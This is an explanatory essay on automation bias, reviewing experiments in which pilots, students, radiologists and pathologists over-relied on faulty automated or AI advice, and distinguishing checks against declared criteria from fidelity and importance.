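# Automation bias in AI-assisted decisions: the difference between meeting declared criteria and being important

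## Automation bias, declared criteria and importance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of seeking and weighing other available evidence. Much of the early research on it studied pilots, and later work studied doctors, clerical reviewers and chatbot users. AI systems now produce results faster than anyone can read them, so organisations often use a second program to check them. The person who receives a result sees the checker's mark beside it and has to decide how much weight to give that mark.

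An investment fund might want to know the greenhouse gas emissions of several thousand companies. An AI system reads one company's annual report and extracts a figure, 533 tonnes for 2020. A short program then checks that the entry is a number and not a percentage, that the unit is tonnes of carbon dioxide, that the year is one the fund asked for, and that the same figure appears somewhere in the report. The entry passes and a green tick appears. An analyst sees it and clicks "approve", and 533 goes into the fund's database.

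A sequence like this, with some automated steps and some human ones, is a decision pipeline. The conditions in the short program are its declared criteria, which someone wrote down in advance and which a result must meet to pass. Engineers also call them a contract or a specification. A check is any procedure that establishes whether a result meets the declared criteria. For example, test suites run a program on prepared inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, schema validators compare data with a prescribed format, and proof checkers check each step of a formal mathematical proof.

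The fund is invented, but Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers nearly the same job, without the automatic check. Each worker saw ten emissions tables from company reports. Above each table was a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker was asked whether it was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions along its value chain.) The researchers wrote the supposed AI answers themselves and planted the errors by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on such tables.

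Workers caught 82% of the errors with changed digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Each percentage is based on very few tables, so the exact size of the gap means little. But it is believable that the same people, using the same screens, were better at comparing a number with a table than at judging whether it was the right kind of number.

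### Errors of commission, errors of omission and complacency

Researchers who studied people in simulated cockpits sorted their mistakes into commission errors and omission errors, terms still in use. A commission error is acting on an automated recommendation that is wrong. For example, the AI system returns 553 where the table has 533, and the analyst approves it with the table open on the same screen. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose the company corrected its 2020 figure in a later report. The fund's program has no rule about corrections, so it shows no warning, and so the analyst doesn't check for a correction.

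Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring an automated system less closely than the job requires, usually because the system has worked well so far. Researchers treated the two separately for a long time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, combined them in one model based on attention. According to the review, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as when an analyst has four hundred ticks to get through and a client on the phone. Complacency does harm only when the system fails, so it can go on for months without consequences. Automation bias appears in how much weight a person gives the system's output when making a decision. Either can cause an omission error, and it is often hard for an observer to tell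 which one did.

Some causes of automation bias are mundane. Beck and colleagues required half their workers to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those workers marked fewer figures as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not suffer. Attitude mattered more than the extra typing. Workers who had said a week earlier that they liked AI and automation accepted more wrong figures than the sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

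Relying on machines can still make sense. If the AI system gets 999 figures in 1,000 right, approving most of them at a glance may be a good use of an analyst's time. People can also under-rely on an automated system, giving its output less weight than its accuracy warrants. This happened in the same experiment. One figure, for the company BlackBerry, was correct, but recognizing that took some knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of the workers handled it correctly.

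### Three questions about one approved figure

The analyst's click resolves less than it seems to, because at least three things might be in doubt about the 533 and the "approve" button does not record which one the analyst had in mind.

One question is whether the figure meets the declared criteria. The program established that it does, and it will check this more reliably than a tired analyst would.

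Another question is how well the criteria express what the fund wanted, which is their fidelity. The 533 comes from a real table, one of the ten in the experiment, for the Zurich department store Jelmoli. A footnote says the store's Scope 3 figure covers commuting, business travel, waste, paper, toner, catering and a few other things. If the fund wanted the emissions from making and shipping the goods a company sells, the number meets every criterion but doesn't answer the fund's question, because those goods are not on the list. The fund can add a criterion about the goods, and probably should, but somebody still has to judge whether the longer list expresses what the fund wanted, because running the program again can't determine that.

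Even a figure that meets the right criteria may not matter to the decision. Suppose the fund repairs its criteria and obtains exactly the kind of figure it had in mind, correct to the tonne, but its own rules forbid it to hold shares in retailers such as this one. The fund would have decided not to buy the shares even without the figure.

People can move from any of these to the next without noticing. The analyst sees a column of green ticks and puts the ticked figures at the front of the quarterly report as the quarter's findings. The figures only passed a check against criteria about units and years, but everyone then treats them as if someone had judged them important. Because the check made no error, it is open to dispute whether this should count as automation bias. The result still looks much the same, because a mark from a machine has replaced a judgment that someone needed to make.

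### Verification and validation

For decades, engineers have used the terms "verification" and "validation" for part of this distinction. Verifying a product means checking whether it meets its specification. Validating it means checking whether it does what its users need in the conditions in which they will use it. A ramp with exactly the slope in the drawings passes verification, but it fails validation if wheelchair users can't get up it.

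Verification tests whether something meets the declared criteria, so every check in the sense used here is a verification tool, including a schema validator, despite its name. Fidelity belongs with validation, but it is narrower. Engineers normally validate a finished product with users in the room. Fidelity is a property of the written criteria, so people can examine it before there is any product, by asking what could satisfy every line and still disappoint them. If the criteria expressed the users' needs completely, anything that passed verification would pass validation too. Validation exists as a separate activity because written criteria are hardly ever that complete.

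Good validation catches products that nobody would use, but it doesn't usually show whether a product is important. It normally starts from a stated need and tests whether the product meets it, without covering what the person would have done otherwise. For example, a doctor might ask for a scan that tells two diseases apart and get one that does so perfectly. Whether the patient is better off still depends on how likely each disease was to begin with, what treatments exist, and which one the patient was about to get anyway. Neither the scanner's specification nor the doctor's request includes these facts.

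### Importance as the value of information

Importance, then, is how much a result matters to a stated purpose, and the measure of it is what the result would change in decisions or in understanding. For decisions there is an exact version, the value of information. It is the best expected outcome with the result, minus the best expected outcome without it. In symbols:

V = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[u(a) | x] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

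Here a is an action, u(a) is how well things turn out if one takes it, x is a possible result, and P(x) is its probability. The term on the right is what a person can expect from the best action available now. The term on the left is what they can expect if they wait for the result and then choose the best action given that result, averaged over the possible results.

V leaves out the resources needed to get the result. It can't be negative, because a person can always ignore the result and act as planned, which on average turns out as well as it would have without the result. V is above zero only if at least one possible result would make another action better than the planned one. Otherwise V is zero, however accurate the result is.

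Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, describe the standard view in economics that information has value if, and only if, it is instrumental for a decision. Health economists calculate this value in practice. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, introduce the calculation as a way to work out whether a health system with a fixed budget should collect more evidence before it decides what to fund.

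The best-known example of a sound test with no value comes from *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Baron, Beattie and Hershey, 1988), which uses fictitious diseases. A patient's symptoms and history point to globoma, with a probability of 0.8. If it isn't globoma, it is popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. The only test, the ET scan, is always positive for patients with popitis, always negative for those with flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative for those with globoma. Should the doctor order it?

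Put popitis and flapemia at 0.1 each and imagine a hundred such patients.

| | Positive scan | Negative scan | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globoma | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Popitis | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Flapemia | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Globoma is present in 40 of the 50 patients with a positive scan and 40 of the 50 with a negative scan, or 80% of each group. The doctor therefore treats for globoma after either result, as they would have without the scan. If a cure counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the best expected outcome is 0.8 without the scan and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 with it, so the scan has zero value for the treatment decision.

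The scan is a valid test, and the doctor learns something from a positive result. It rules out flapemia and doubles the probability of popitis, from 0.1 to 0.2, but it does not change what the doctor should do. The answer also does not depend on the two rarer diseases being equally likely. If flapemia were impossible and popitis had a probability of 0.2, 60 of every 100 patients would have positive scans and 40 of those 60 would have globoma, so globoma would still be the disease to treat.

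The same scan becomes useful if the circumstances change. If globoma has a probability of 0.4 and the other two diseases 0.3 each, a doctor without the scan treats for globoma and cures 40 patients in a hundred. With the scan, a positive result means 20 patients with globoma and 30 with popitis, so the doctor treats for popitis. A negative result likewise points to flapemia, and the doctor cures 60 patients in all. The scan also helps at the original probabilities if the doctor can try a second treatment when the first fails. Without the scan, the doctor has to guess between popitis and flapemia on the second try and cures 90 patients in all. With the scan, the doctor cures all 100. The scan's value rises from nothing to 20 or 10 extra cures per hundred patients, but no test of the scanner would reveal this, because its accuracy is the same in every case.

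Many people who saw the original problem said they would do the scan even if it was expensive, but they may have miscalculated. Eliaz and Schotter made the calculation much easier and used real money. They hid $20 in one of two boxes. Box A held the prize with certainty in one state of the world and with probability 0.6 in the other, so it was the better choice in both. Before choosing, subjects could pay 50 cents to learn which state they were in, and 18 of 23 did. Another group first had to name the box they would pick in each state, which should have made it clear that the information couldn't help them choose, but 11 of 21 still paid. When the offer came after the choice but before the payout, only one of 21 people accepted it.

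Eliaz and Schotter argue that people want to feel confident when they decide, and will pay for that feeling even when it can't change the decision. The groups were small, the fee was trivial and no machine gave advice, so the experiment is not evidence about automation bias. But a green tick also appears just as someone is about to decide, and at least some of its appeal probably comes from the same wish to feel confident.

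The formula assumes that the person gives the result the weight it deserves. Someone with automation bias gives it too much weight and can end up worse off for having it, which the formula rules out for an ideal decision-maker. Somebody also has to supply a list of possible actions, with probabilities and payoffs. For a result whose point is understanding, such as a theorem, there is usually no such list, and people have to judge what else the result would let them explain or prove. In both cases, judging a result's importance requires knowing its purpose, which a check against declared criteria doesn't provide.

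Automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis and in writing with a chatbot, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent assessment of how common the bias is. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. The proposed remedies, which range from training in AI use to drills that test whether staff rely on it too much, also depend heavily on the setting.

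## Pilots and students following a faulty automated aid

The best-known early experiments on automation bias came out of research on airline checklists, the written steps crews follow when something goes wrong. Around 1990, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were testing electronic versions in a flight simulator. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared two electronic designs with a paper checklist. One design required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the other marked items as complete automatically.

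Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave crews with paper or electronic checklists an emergency in which they might have to shut down an engine. The automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical study of the evidence, 75% complied, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Mosier, Palmer and Degani conclude that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on what it shows about the state of the aircraft. They warn of the same effect when crews run through the steps from memory, so the danger comes with any procedure that people can finish without checking the engine.

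The two percentages are probably less reliable than their fame suggests. Degani and Palmer's simulation used twelve crews from one airline. If, as seems likely, the engine emergency took place in this simulation, about four crews used each type of checklist, and the famous result is a difference between three crews and one.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later found the same behaviour in professional pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They traced such errors to a mental shortcut, in which pilots relied on what the automation displayed instead of searching carefully for other information. More experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

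Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial from this research in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them of five indicators of an engine fire they could check besides the alert system's message. During the flight, the system displayed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

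The pilots knew the right rule and could state it an hour or so later, but they didn't apply it. The trial can't show how much of this was due to the computer, because it had no group of pilots who had to notice problems without one.

### The same events with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that made that comparison in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the research. Eighty students sat one at a time at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed an instruction. The researchers told these students that the gauges and the map were always right, but that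 the aid was not.

Each student faced 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid's instruction was wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, with the correct reading on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. (One sentence in the NASA report puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%. The averages imply 59%, which agrees with the error rate in Aviation Today.)

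Students with the aid still did better overall. Combining the averages in Skitka's report shows where they gained and lost.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct announcement | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no announcement | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other entries from the total. It is probably a product of the scoring, since someone without an aid can't follow its wrong instructions. Taken at face value, the aid added about eleven correct responses when it worked and led to about six fewer when it failed. For anyone who cares only about the total, the aid is worth keeping. An airline might disagree, because a few of the missed events could matter more than all the others together.

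The students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of the events, when it actually announced 94%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right. The aid did not free them to track more accurately with the joystick than the students without one, and they found the session just as difficult.

### Accountability, training and a second person

Holding pilots accountable for their decisions, an obvious remedy, had no significant effect when Mosier and colleagues tried it with their glass-cockpit pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

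Accountability can also make people more likely to follow software's recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not consider it particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias, because these people followed the software to protect themselves, not because they believed it. The distinction makes little difference to the defendant. In practice, the effect of accountability depends on whether people have to answer for how they reached a decision or only for departing from the recommendation.

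Another possible remedy is to have a second person watch the instruments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in an experiment that Skitka also describes in the NASA report. The pairs were just as likely to miss unannounced events (omission errors) and to follow wrong instructions (commission errors). Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but the co-pilot also had to do 75 multiplications, to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six possible errors of each type.

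A co-pilot who is busy doing arithmetic is not an ideal checker, so the result doesn't show that every form of double-checking fails. However, Skitka mentions a parallel study with real pilots in which the errors also persisted in crews. The proposed reason is social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they share a job. In a crew of two with an aid, each person can leave the monitoring to the other person and the aid.

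The researchers also varied what they told the students. They told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

Neither the word "Verify" nor the order to check made a difference. Students who had learned about the errors made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions and 3.31 for those ordered to check, but their omission errors did not fall. This makes some sense, because a trained person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction but has to remember to check without a prompt when the aid displays nothing.

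### Shortcuts, trust and attention

One of researchers' two main explanations for these errors is that people take a shortcut, saving effort by accepting the machine's cue instead of looking for themselves. Skitka told Aviation Today that "People like to take short cuts." They don't have to think the machine is wiser than they are to stop scanning the gauges, because it is usually right and it is quicker.

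The overtrust explanation is that people rely on an automated aid more than its performance warrants. They may look at the gauges, see that the readings conflict with the aid, and still follow the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human aid by a wide margin. Participants who were told why the automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

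The two explanations call for different remedies. A better display might be enough if people aren't looking, but it won't be enough if they look and then dismiss what they see, because then their beliefs about the machine have to change.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios that removed the need to look. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. After making sure that every student understood the conflict, the researchers stated how reliable each source was, for instance 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges. The students generally went with the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also produced no overall preference for the computer.

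Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check other sources, not because they check and then discount them. The scenarios support this, but students were also given the machine's true reliability, which is what an overtrusting person misjudges. A student who reads "correct 50% of the time" is unlikely to overtrust the machine. The averages also hid differences between students, some of whom consistently leaned towards the computer in the airplane scenario while others leaned towards the gauges.

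The car and power-plant scenarios pointed to another possible cause, a preference for action. When one source called for action and the other implied that all was well, people tended to favour the first, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The preference disappeared when acting meant stopping the car in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the flight experiments, wrong instructions usually called for action while the gauges implied that none was needed. Some of those commission errors may therefore have come from this preference, and would have occurred with any alarm.

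Simulators give better evidence of whether people check an aid's advice because they can record the checks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an aid displays a diagnosis, which the operator can check against a few readings. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, so the clicks show which readings the operator opened. In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most had not checked it properly, and only a minority of those who had checked all the necessary readings still made the error. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during training checked less.

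The remaining minority had the right readings open and went ahead anyway. Manzey and colleagues think that some of them actively discounted the readings. Others opened the right window but seem not to have noticed the contradiction. A log of clicks or a signed review form would show all these people as having checked.

The attention-based model in the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is consistent with most of this. People who have come to rely on a system give less attention to the information that would expose its errors, especially when they are busy with something else. They either never look at the contrary evidence or look at it without taking it in. The review treats overtrust as the cause of both complacency and automation bias, so on this view trusting a system too much often leads people to check it too little.

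Two findings fit the model less well. If attention simply moved to the competing task, Skitka's students with the aid should have tracked the circle better, but they didn't. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people who had only one task to do, many of them in medicine. The bias seems to get worse under a heavy workload but not to require one.

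The type of output may also affect how much harm a faulty aid does. In an experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do about it. Each aid improved the pilots' decisions when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action. Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in their own comparison of three aids, where the bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. A system that only reports a diagnosis or a pass mark may therefore still cause the problem.

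Which explanation applies probably depends on how hard the evidence is to get. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that in early work by Skitka's group, where all the relevant information was easy to see, belief in the authority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed wrong recommendations. In a later experiment the link was fairly weak, and the researchers argued that vigilance and effort matter more once people have to find the information themselves. On the whole, the flight and life-support experiments suggest that failure to look is the more common cause, and that misplaced trust accounts for many of the remaining cases.

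### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to define two forms of automation bias. Weak automation bias means following the machine's output, or lack of output, without consulting available evidence that contradicts it, as the students who never glanced at the gauges did. Strong automation bias means following the machine despite having attended to such evidence, as did the people in the life-support simulator who read the contrary values, understood them and still accepted the diagnosis.

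"Weak" and "strong" describe how far a person has engaged with the evidence, not how much damage follows. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine without looking has only weak automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues separate the two forms because they think people are at fault in different ways. Someone with the weak form has been negligent, like a person who signs a document without reading it. Someone with the strong form has examined the evidence but treated the machine's judgment as more authoritative than their own. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in high-stakes work, this person has given up a judgment they had a duty to make.

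They cite medical trials and a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) as evidence that the strong form exists. In the game, a player studied a partner's past choices, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice before deciding whether to cooperate too. Among players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. A failure to look at the evidence can't explain the change, because these players had already studied their partner's choices and reached a judgment.

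Someone who is unsure of their own judgment and has seen the system do well may have good reason to defer to it, in which case "bias" is the wrong word. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on whether the user relies on the system more than its abilities warrant, not on how confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, but without much confidence. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular incomes, but defers to it anyway because it has usually been accurate.

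The example is persuasive because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system about this applicant. Without such a reason, the objection is still fairly strong. Someone who follows a system that is right more often than they are will sometimes make an error by following it, and one bad result doesn't show that they trusted it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this, allowing that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people can't verify in a reasonable time or at all.

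Both forms require contrary evidence that was available to the person. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when every instrument reading is consistent with it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the person must have been able to recognise the evidence as contradictory by making a full effort with the expertise their job demands, a condition they call inferential access. The footnote under the department store's emissions table meets this condition because an analyst who knows the subject could read it on the same screen, but a correction in one of several thousand later reports might not.

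The condition is harder to apply to a result that has passed a sound check. In the cockpit, the contrary evidence showed that the machine's output was false. The fund's rule against holding shares in retailers contradicts only the analyst's conclusion that the store's figure belongs at the front of the quarterly report. An experiment that counted how often people accepted wrong outputs would record no error here, although the analyst had the rule at hand and didn't consult it.

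Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude operators who had no time to verify. The system held the evidence, but these operators could not consult it, and it makes little sense to accuse people of neglecting a check they could not have made. Their example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel's armed forces used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved some targets after only a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify, the resulting killings were cases of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias, which puts the responsibility on more than the individual analyst.

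The exclusion is hard to apply consistently. Jovchevski and colleagues present the American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 as a case of automation bias. Operators followed the system's threat classifications although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong, and the missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three crew members. If those operators had only moments to decide, the exclusion should cover them too. Nobody can settle such cases from approval records, because a careless reviewer and an overloaded one leave the same entries. The distinction still matters, because training might help an analyst who has ten minutes to check each figure and doesn't, but it can't help one who has three seconds.

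## Physicians given wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still follow wrong advice from a language model. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

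Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short written vignettes. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's six recommendations unaltered, and planted errors in three of the six for the other 22. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

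For every vignette, the physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against them. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and one or two points for the other answers, depending on how good they were. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

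Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The loss on the altered vignettes was probably larger than the difference between these averages. The plan was to compare the groups across all cases, so the averages appear to include the three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the three altered ones, where it would be about 23 points before adjustment.

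The trial can't show whether the training helped. As Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The course may have prevented many errors or none. (Qazi's group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

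Automation bias also may not explain all of the lost points. In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians who had been trained to use language models but worked without one scored only 42.6%. If the later vignettes were about as hard, many of the physicians would have struggled with them alone, and some may have had good reason to defer to the model. An expert with plenty of time could have found the planted errors, but these physicians had about twelve minutes per patient.

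### Correct judgments dropped for wrong outputs

One way to deal with this problem is to record people's judgments before they see the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

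The researchers used a real system's own errors rather than planting them. They trained the system on one set of breast cancer images and also used it on images from other sources, where it did worse. About half of its results on the 20 images were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations, a measure from an older review of medical studies. In a negative consultation, a person's first judgment is correct, the machine's output is wrong, and the person's final judgment is wrong. In a positive consultation, correct advice replaces a wrong first judgment. An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one DNA sequencing method needs at least that share. If a pathologist places a sample above the threshold when it is really below, the laboratory may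 run the test and miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The experts made 560 estimates with the AI system. In 67 of them, they switched to the AI system's side of the threshold. Of these changes, 38 were negative consultations and 29 were positive. The negative consultations were about 7% of all estimates, within the 6% to 11% range that the older review found in other medical fields.

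The 7% understates the risk in cases where a negative consultation was possible, because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI system was right or the expert's first judgment was already wrong. On the other hand, no group estimated the images twice without AI. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and some would probably have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway. A few of the 38 changes may therefore have agreed with the AI system by coincidence, and so may a few of the 29.

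With the AI system, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. Yet when they moved their estimates across the laboratory's cutoff for testing to agree with the system, they were wrong more often than right. This can happen because the size of an error doesn't determine whether it changes the laboratory's decision. Suppose the true share is 28%. An expert who moves from 45% to 35% is ten points closer, but the laboratory would have run the test either way. If another expert moves from 27% to 23%, a change of only four points, the laboratory may reject a usable sample.

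### Time pressure and anchoring

There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the ten-second limit. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The evidence is weak, because the errors varied so much within each set of 19 that the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown also differs from the pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of samples still waiting.

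There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI system when they were short of time. Most of its influence came from smaller shifts that never crossed the threshold. Researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number or other piece of information that one has already seen. A common measure of it is the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here, I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Someone who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

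Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much the expert's first estimate and the AI estimate each contributed to the final one.

| Estimates included | Weight of expert's first estimate | Weight of AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
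| AI further from the truth than the expert's first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Giving advice a weight of about a half can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and about equally good estimates is usually better than either one alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is often too little.

The last two rows suggest that the experts could partly tell good advice from bad, but still gave the bad advice considerable weight. They may be worse at telling the difference than they appear. When someone's first estimate is far off, the next one tends to be better even without help, and this alone would bring it closer to an accurate AI estimate.

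More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI system, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. In the glass-cockpit study, by contrast, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. This may be because the pathologists had to judge every image, while the pilots had to notice that something was missing. The pathologists also felt more confident with the AI system, and the more they relied on it, the more confident they were. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has checked the output independently.

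### Mammograms and the effect of experience

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment with planted errors. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a category supposedly suggested by a new AI system but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

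Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops are very large, but the AI was wrong in three of every ten suggestions, far more often than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

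Later work has found a similar pattern on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI system had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Those 30 readings came from only a few people, so they are weak evidence that experts are immune, especially since the experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were not.

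Both experiments tested commission errors. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. As with Skitka's students, the absence of a warning made people less likely to find problems they could often find on their own.

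It is less clear that wrong advice misleads physicians because it comes from an AI. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. In the trust game, by contrast, only the supposed AI advice had a significant effect. Doctors are used to asking colleagues for a second opinion, so their automation bias may partly be a habit of deferring to any adviser who seems competent.

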